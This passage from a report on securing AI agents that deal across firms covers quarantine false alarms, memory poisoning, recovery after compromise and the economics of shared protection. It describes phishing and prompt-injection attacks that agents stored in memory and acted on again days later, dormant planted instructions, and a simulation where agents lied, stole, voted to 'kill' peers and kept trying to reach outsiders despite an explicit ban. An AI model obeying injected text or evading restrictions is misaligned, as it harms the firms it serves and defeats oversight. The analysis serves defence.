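|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 9.5 | 5.0 | 66% |
| Two independent checks, each 95% and 5%, both required | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |

Requiring two checks works well only if they make different mistakes, as with votes among agents. Comparing a suspicious message with the agent's tool log would add new evidence, but if the agent belongs to a supplier, the supplier has that log.

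DynaTrust's 2.2% false-alarm rate can't be used in this calculation because it is a rate per harmless task, not per honest agent. An agent does many tasks, so the rate per agent could be much higher. If false alarms were independent, 89% of honest agents would have at least one false alarm over 100 harmless tasks. This helps explain why isolating agents after a single failed check did so much damage in the test.

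Whether to act on an alarm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In the first row of the table, quarantining all 59 agents is worthwhile if stopping a compromised agent prevents more than about five times the harm caused by stopping an honest one. That may be true of agents that make large payments, but probably not of agents that only answer questions about delivery dates. The firm can also respond in stages. It might hold a suspected agent's payments for an hour while someone looks at the evidence, and disconnect the agent fully only if the evidence supports the suspicion.

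### Provoking a quarantine

A supplier whose agent is wrongly quarantined may lose an order because the agent couldn't answer before the deadline, and other agents that depend on that agent's work may fail. If the software also discards the agent's memory, the supplier loses the record of what it had agreed with the buyer.

An attacker may want an honest agent quarantined, for example to exclude a rival supplier just before bidding closes. The simplest method is a false accusation, such as the smear campaign on Microsoft's platform, which drew in 42 agents. An attacker could also get an honest agent to quote suspicious text so that a filter blames the agent, or compromise enough jurors to outvote the rest. Under a rule like DynaTrust's, new agents are the easiest targets because one or two false alarms could isolate them.

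Agents can also vote to remove a member on false grounds. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents accepted false information from each other without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

A firm can make this harder by treating complaints from other agents as a reason to investigate, not as evidence. It should then base its decision on records the accuser can't write to, such as the network's own log. A quarantine that ends automatically unless an employee renews it would limit the harm from mistakes, but it would also release a compromised agent if nobody reviewed the case in time.

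### A malicious address used again after 46 hours

The New York start-up Emergence AI published Emergence World 2, the simulation with the vote, in September 2026. Barkley counts seven worlds, while Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, and other reports count eight. Each was a small town with ten agents. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the towns started on 29 June from identical conditions, with more than 120 tools for their agents. In each of seven towns, all the agents ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth town mixed several models.

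The researchers attacked the towns in three ways. From the fourth day, they sent the agents three waves of phishing messages. The first wave came from an unknown sender and the second appeared to come from another resident. Both linked to a malicious page, while the third put the harmful instructions in the message itself. On the tenth day, a forged memo from the town's administration claimed that people were planning to shut down the agents' world. On the thirteenth, the agents got access to a tool, openly labelled as the product of a hack, for reading each other's private notes.

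One town ran out of energy before it faced the attacks. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that agents in the other seven recognised the phishing and warned each other. Some kept interacting with the malicious content anyway, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious address again.

By then, the phishing messages had stopped and the agents had identified the threat. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that a check straight after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over. But the address was still in memory. Blocking the address in the network would have stopped this attempt, but not attempts that relied on other stored text. To recover, someone would have had to find and remove what the agents had saved.

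Corrections had a similar weakness. Agents in the DeepSeek town checked the forged memo and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. In the Claude town, the correction took two days, and by then the agents had built further ideas on the false threat.

The Claude agents also decided, without any attack, to contact people outside the simulation. Inc. Russia reports that the agents kept pursuing this shared goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions, and gave up only when the researchers removed the means of contact. This fits the case for cutting a quarantined agent's connections in software instead of telling it to stay silent.

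The reopened address is a single case, and each model had only one town, so the study can't show how often stored attacks come back or which models recover best. The researchers also designed the towns to expose weaknesses. They recommend longer tests and better separation between agents' memories and tools.

### Cleaning memory without restoring the attack

Other experiments suggest that agents readily store malicious text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested 16 scenarios in which emails and calendar invitations contained such text, using agents with a simulated working week in memory. The agents stored it in 98% of cases on average, and it later affected their behaviour in 60%. An agent that treated memories as examples of past work rather than facts was less likely to act on them.

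Before each scenario, the researchers restored the agents' memories to a clean copy. A firm can do this only if it has a copy from before the compromise and knows when it began. If the firm keeps nightly copies for 30 days but the attacker got in 45 days ago, every copy may contain the attacker's text. Restoring an older copy also erases legitimate orders and messages saved since that copy was made, which staff have to add back from a source the agent couldn't change.

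The alternative is to remove only the harmful entries. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied an attack that spread among personal assistants through the files they shared and the notes they kept. In that study, a generic classifier separated infected memories from clean ones perfectly. But the injected text was unusually distinctive, whereas a false bank account number looks just like a real one. To find the false number, the firm needs provenance, a record of which entries came from the sales agent and which summaries drew on them. It can then check every affected entry against the original source or delete it.

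An attack can also persist outside the agent's memory. The main example in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) is a dormant instruction that a later email activates. Deleting the email leaves the stored instruction in place, and replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious plug-in. If the compromised agent could change the backups, restoring them may bring the attack back. Matsuoka found no public report of the complete scenario by August 2026, though researchers have demonstrated its separate parts.

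DynaTrust's replacement has the same weakness. Discarding the memory removes text that the attacker planted there, but it doesn't help if the attacker changed the role description that the copy inherits, or if the model that the copy and the original share contains a backdoor. The copy also reconnects to the original's partners, any of which may have stored the attacker's text and could pass it back.

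For this reason, firms that deal with each other may need to clean up together. Suppose a compromised agent in either firm compromises, on average, 0.6 agents in its own firm and 0.5 in the other. An outbreak confined to one firm would die out, but while the firms stay connected, each compromised agent leads to 1.1 more and the outbreak grows. Matsuoka calculates a similar growth factor of 1.092 for two groups of agents, which falls to 0.381 with isolation and limits on stored text. Both sets of figures are invented, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict real outbreaks.

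The supplier therefore shouldn't reconnect the sales agent merely because it has behaved well for an afternoon. Staff should first find how the attacker got in, close that route, issue new keys and test the agent with its restored memory. The buyer can't inspect any of this directly, but it can ask for a signed account of the repair, start with small orders and keep checking bank details independently.

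### Five questions for judging a defence

Yang and colleagues propose five questions for any defence: which attack path it blocks, what it observes, what it can change, what it must trust, and what it can recover. The table applies them to three of the methods in this section.

| Question | DynaTrust | Message-graph detector | Restoring memory from a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which path does it block? | Harmful instructions between agents | Spread that changes the pattern of messages | The return of an attack through memory |
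| What does it observe? | Instructions and each sender's record | Messages and the connections between agents | Stored entries and, ideally, their origins |
| What can it change? | It blocks instructions and replaces agents | It can trigger a block or a quarantine | It replaces or deletes stored text |
| What must it trust? | Most jurors, and the model and role that the copy inherits | Complete and unaltered logs | The saved copy and the estimated date of the attack |
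| What can it recover? | The agent's place in the team | Nothing by itself | The memory, but not money or leaked data |

None of the three covers the whole path from the supplier's infected document to the false payment. Combining them would help, but a firm would still have to recover the money, tell rival suppliers about any leaked bids and correct the reports that other agents had written from false information.

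Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread, and have evaluated it less directly than prevention or containment. The gap is largest where an attack leaves stored memories, files, delegated permissions or newly created agents. Existing evaluations also provide little evidence on how to remove an agent's access in open systems, because nearly all of them keep the same members throughout. In a useful experiment, researchers would compromise agents belonging to two owners and let each owner clean up using only its own logs. They would then leave the repaired agents running for at least several days and count how many acted on the attacker's text again.

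## Who has an incentive to secure the weakest agent?

The supplier has to rebuild its sales agent after the attack, but the buyer loses the money. The supplier therefore has little reason to spend much on preventing the loss. The buyer has a strong reason but can't change the supplier's agent. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and people tend to spend too little on preventing it.

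The buyer may also spend too little on protecting its own agent. If much of its risk comes from partners, this protection removes only part of the risk and may not seem worth the price.

### Two owners who can harm each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models this problem using airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage can still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that was checked in at Malta and that nobody inspected at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

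The same model can describe two firms, A and B, whose agents deal with each other. An attacker compromises an unprotected agent directly with probability *p*, and its owner then loses *L*. Protection costs *c* and removes the direct risk. An unprotected agent also passes a compromise to the other firm's agent with probability *q*, even if that agent is protected. A firm whose agent is compromised twice still loses only *L*.

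If B is protected, A can pay *c* or accept an expected loss of *pL*. Protection is worth buying if

*c* < *pL*

If B is unprotected, A expects to lose *c* + *qL* with protection and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* without it. Protection is then worth buying only if

*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

The limit is lower because B's agent might have caused the same loss anyway. With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.3 and *L* = $100,000, the limits are $20,000 and $14,000. The table shows what each firm expects to pay, in thousands of dollars, if protection costs $17,000.

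| | B protects | B doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | A: 17, B: 17 | A: 47, B: 20 |
| A doesn't protect | A: 20, B: 47 | A: 44, B: 44 |

If both firms protect their agents, a firm that stopped would pay 20 instead of 17. If neither does, a firm that started alone would pay 47 instead of 44. Both situations are therefore stable, although each firm pays more than twice as much when neither protects its agent. To move to the better situation, each firm needs a good reason to believe that the other will protect its agent too.

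If protection costs $25,000, neither firm will buy it whatever the other does, so reassuring each firm that the other will buy it isn't enough. Yet both would be better off if both bought it, because each would pay $25,000 instead of $44,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it takes a payment, a penalty or an enforceable rule.

More partners can make the problem much worse. A bomb in a bag destroys only one plane, but a computer virus can reach every machine on a network. Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to protect one computer falls towards zero as the number of unprotected ones grows. Agents are more like computers than planes, because they can send the same text to every partner. For a purchasing agent with nine unprotected suppliers, each with a 0.3 chance of passing on a compromise, protection against direct attacks is worth only about $800 (0.7⁹ × $20,000).

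### Where agents depart from the model

The model assumes that protection does nothing against contagion. That was roughly true of the airlines, since only El Al screened bags transferred from other airlines. But an agent's owner can check what partners send. For example, a register of vetted bank accounts blocks a false account number whether the attacker sends it directly or through a supplier.

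Suppose protection also blocks a share *r* of the contagion from a partner. If B is unprotected, protection is now worth buying for A if

*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *rqL*

If *r* is one-half, the limit rises from $14,000 to $29,000. At a cost of $17,000, A would then protect its agent even if B did not, so it is no longer stable for neither firm to protect. In general, if *r* is greater than *p*, protection is more worthwhile for a firm when its partner does not protect its own agent.

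Better defences create a different problem. At a cost of $25,000, A would protect its agent if B didn't. B would then have no reason to pay for protection, because A's agent would no longer endanger it. Kunreuther and Heal find a similar pattern with vaccination, where some people rely on others to get vaccinated.

The assumption that a loss can happen only once also matters. A summary of the theory published by the National Academies lists it among three conditions that together can lead to underinvestment. It fits a plane, which can only be destroyed once, but a firm can lose money through one partner and confidential bids through another. If the losses add up, protection is worth $20,000 to A whatever B does. Neither firm then has a reason to wait for the other, but A still ignores the $30,000 that its protection saves B.

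The model also fixes *p* and *q* in advance, whereas real attackers choose their targets. If a buyer protects itself well against direct attacks, attackers may try its suppliers first. Few firms could estimate either probability for their own agents, so the model is more useful for comparing incentives than for setting a security budget.

### What a firm can do without its partners

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort security controls by who has to act. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded their August 2026 framework. The table gives some examples from the framework.

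| Who has to act | Controls |
|---|---|
| One firm | Separate working memory for each counterparty, few permissions, human approval of large or irreversible deals, limits on an agent's rate of action and total spending |
| Several firms, by agreement | Shared definitions, joint tests, incident reports, a common response plan, rules for settling disputes |
| The operator of a shared platform | Identity checks, logs that reveal tampering, fixed message formats, delays before a deal becomes final, automatic pauses |
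| Nobody yet | Issuing trusted identities to agents across the open internet, stopping a compromise that spreads across several platforms |

Firms have to cooperate even to agree on definitions. Two firms' agents may both use a field called "authorised", but one firm may mean that an employee approved the order and the other that the order is under a spending limit. Reid and colleagues add that, according to OWASP, an attacker could exploit such differences.

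Joint testing requires more cooperation. Each firm would put its agent into a shared test environment that resembles the real one. Testers would deliberately compromise one agent and record what happened to the others over a long period, then share the results with all the firms.

If a firm's suppliers won't take part in a joint test, the firm can build imitations of their agents, perhaps from copies of its own. The test is then only as good as the firm's guesses about how the suppliers' agents work. Joint tests have limits too. An agent may behave differently in a test, and the results become outdated as firms change their agents. Rivals may also be reluctant to reveal how their agents negotiate.

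The framework is most useful for showing a firm which risks it can't remove alone. Reid and colleagues present the controls as options and leave each firm to weigh the cost of the controls against its own risks. They make no policy recommendations, so the framework doesn't settle who should pay for the controls that need cooperation.

### Making protection worth the price

A marketplace or a large buyer can refuse to deal with unprotected agents. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could have done this by requiring its members to screen bags and letting them reject bags from airlines that didn't. Such a rule keeps firms from waiting for each other to act and can make protection worthwhile for a supplier that would otherwise lose business, but someone has to check that members comply.

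The rule may not need to cover everyone at first. *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) studies the smallest group whose protection would lead all the others to follow, and shows that it is also the cheapest group to persuade. That group can still be large. With ten identical firms, the probabilities used above and protection that costs $12,000, eight firms would have to buy protection before it was worth the price to the other two. Setting one rule for all ten is easier, if a marketplace can do so.

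A small penalty for running an unprotected agent can have the same effect as exclusion. If protection costs $17,000, a penalty of just over $3,000 would make it worthwhile even if the other firm had no protection. If it costs $25,000, the penalty would have to exceed $11,000.

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it passes on. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that protection would then be worth up to (*p* + *q*)*L*, or $50,000 in the example. But proving the cause is difficult. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bomb, and a buyer that wants to trace a false invoice has only its own logs. A contract can reduce this problem by requiring both firms to keep signed records, naming an arbitrator and specifying in advance who pays for which losses. Even with a contract, a small supplier can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

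Insurance spreads that cost but doesn't necessarily correct the incentive. An insurer usually pays for its own customer's loss, whoever caused it. If the supplier is unprotected, protecting the buyer's agent reduces the buyer's expected loss by only $14,000, so the buyer's insurer has no reason to offer a discount larger than that. One insurer covering both firms could require both to protect their agents. But if insurers can't tell how careful their customers are, insurance may make those customers less careful.

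Certification lets a supplier prove its agent's protection once instead of separately to every buyer. But the certificate describes the agent as it was when tested, and a new model or tool could make it misleading. There is also no agreed list of what to test. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's scored highest, with 65.3% coverage. That figure is hard to reconcile with their statement that no framework covers a majority of any category of threat, and language models helped draw up the list of threats. The score would be a poor measure of how safe a certified agent is.

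Incident reports warn other firms about an attack, but the firm that reports it bears the embarrassment and perhaps the legal risk. Reid and colleagues say that firms routinely keep such knowledge to themselves. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of a security company, gives examples of slow reporting by AI developers. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm another. The incidents involved agents that exceeded their instructions during training or testing, not agents that an attacker had taken over, but about half of the roughly 30 disclosed incidents affected an outside party, the group that most needs an early warning. Shared reporting would probably work better if a contract set a deadline and protected firms that reported promptly.

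A buyer can also limit what unverified agents can do. It might let them submit quotes but not change bank details, and cap their orders at $500. Unlike a certificate, the cap reduces the buyer's possible loss even if the supplier does nothing. It should apply to the supplier rather than to each agent, since 20 agents with a $500 limit could together take $10,000. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

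### Does official guidance bind anyone?

A contract or admission rule has to define what counts as adequate protection. Several public bodies have published guidance that could help, but none of these documents creates a legal duty for a buyer or supplier:

- The five-country guidance of May 2026 covers privileges, third-party components and human oversight. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that it recommends introducing agents gradually and reassessing them as threats change. It is advice, mainly for critical infrastructure and defence.
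- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the institute's general security controls to AI. NIST calls the overlays guidelines and proposes one for systems with several agents. By 20 October 2026, it had released only an outline for predictive AI, not the part that would cover communication between agents.
- NIST's ten principles for agent identity appeared in a blog post on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for temporary, revocable access and records that an agent can't alter, and NIST accepts that current standards don't fully meet them.
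- OWASP's list of risks for AI agents comes from a non-profit, which has no power to enforce it.

The framework by Reid and colleagues doesn't bind anyone either, and its publication doesn't commit the Australian government to any action.

The most detailed American advice on incidents leaves out the main case here, an agent compromised through prompt injection. On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. So the definition excludes a sales agent that sends a false invoice after reading an attacker's document, though ordinary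 guidance on cyberattacks may still apply.

NIST also plans to update that ordinary guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it intends to cover attacks on agents, examine how firms share evidence and set up a group to exchange lessons. This work would add guidance but no reporting requirements.

Two firms can make any of these documents binding on themselves by writing it into their contract. They would need to turn general advice that is hard to enforce, such as "use least privilege", into terms an auditor can test, such as "the sales agent can't edit the supplier's bank details".

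### The cost to small suppliers

A fixed security cost takes a larger share of revenue from small firms. Certification at $10,000 a year would cost a supplier with $100,000 in sales 10% of its revenue, but a supplier with $10 million only 0.1%. A strict admission rule could therefore exclude honest suppliers that have never had an incident, leaving the buyer with fewer offers. Large suppliers might support an expensive rule because it keeps competitors out.

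Excluding uncertified agents may also fail to remove the risk. A supplier that can't afford certification might have its agent answer the buyer's emails under an employee's name, so the buyer would be dealing with the same agent but know less about it. Cheap protection can also cause problems if it is a vague warning that makes the agent refuse honest requests.

Requirements that rise with the possible harm seem a better compromise. A small supplier could quote prices and take low-value orders after a basic identity check, and would need an independent test only for large orders or access to confidential data. A change of bank account would need a separate check, even for certified suppliers.

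Sometimes it makes sense for the buyer to help pay for the supplier's protection. Suppose protection costs the buyer $13,000 and the small supplier, which has no security staff, $21,000. With the original model's probabilities and losses, the buyer protects its agent, but the supplier doesn't because protection is worth only $20,000 to it. The buyer then faces an expected loss of $30,000 from contagion. If the buyer contributed just over $1,000, the supplier would protect its agent and the buyer would avoid that loss. But if the supplier has ten such customers, each may wait for another to pay, so a marketplace that collects a small fee from all of them may be better able to fund the protection.
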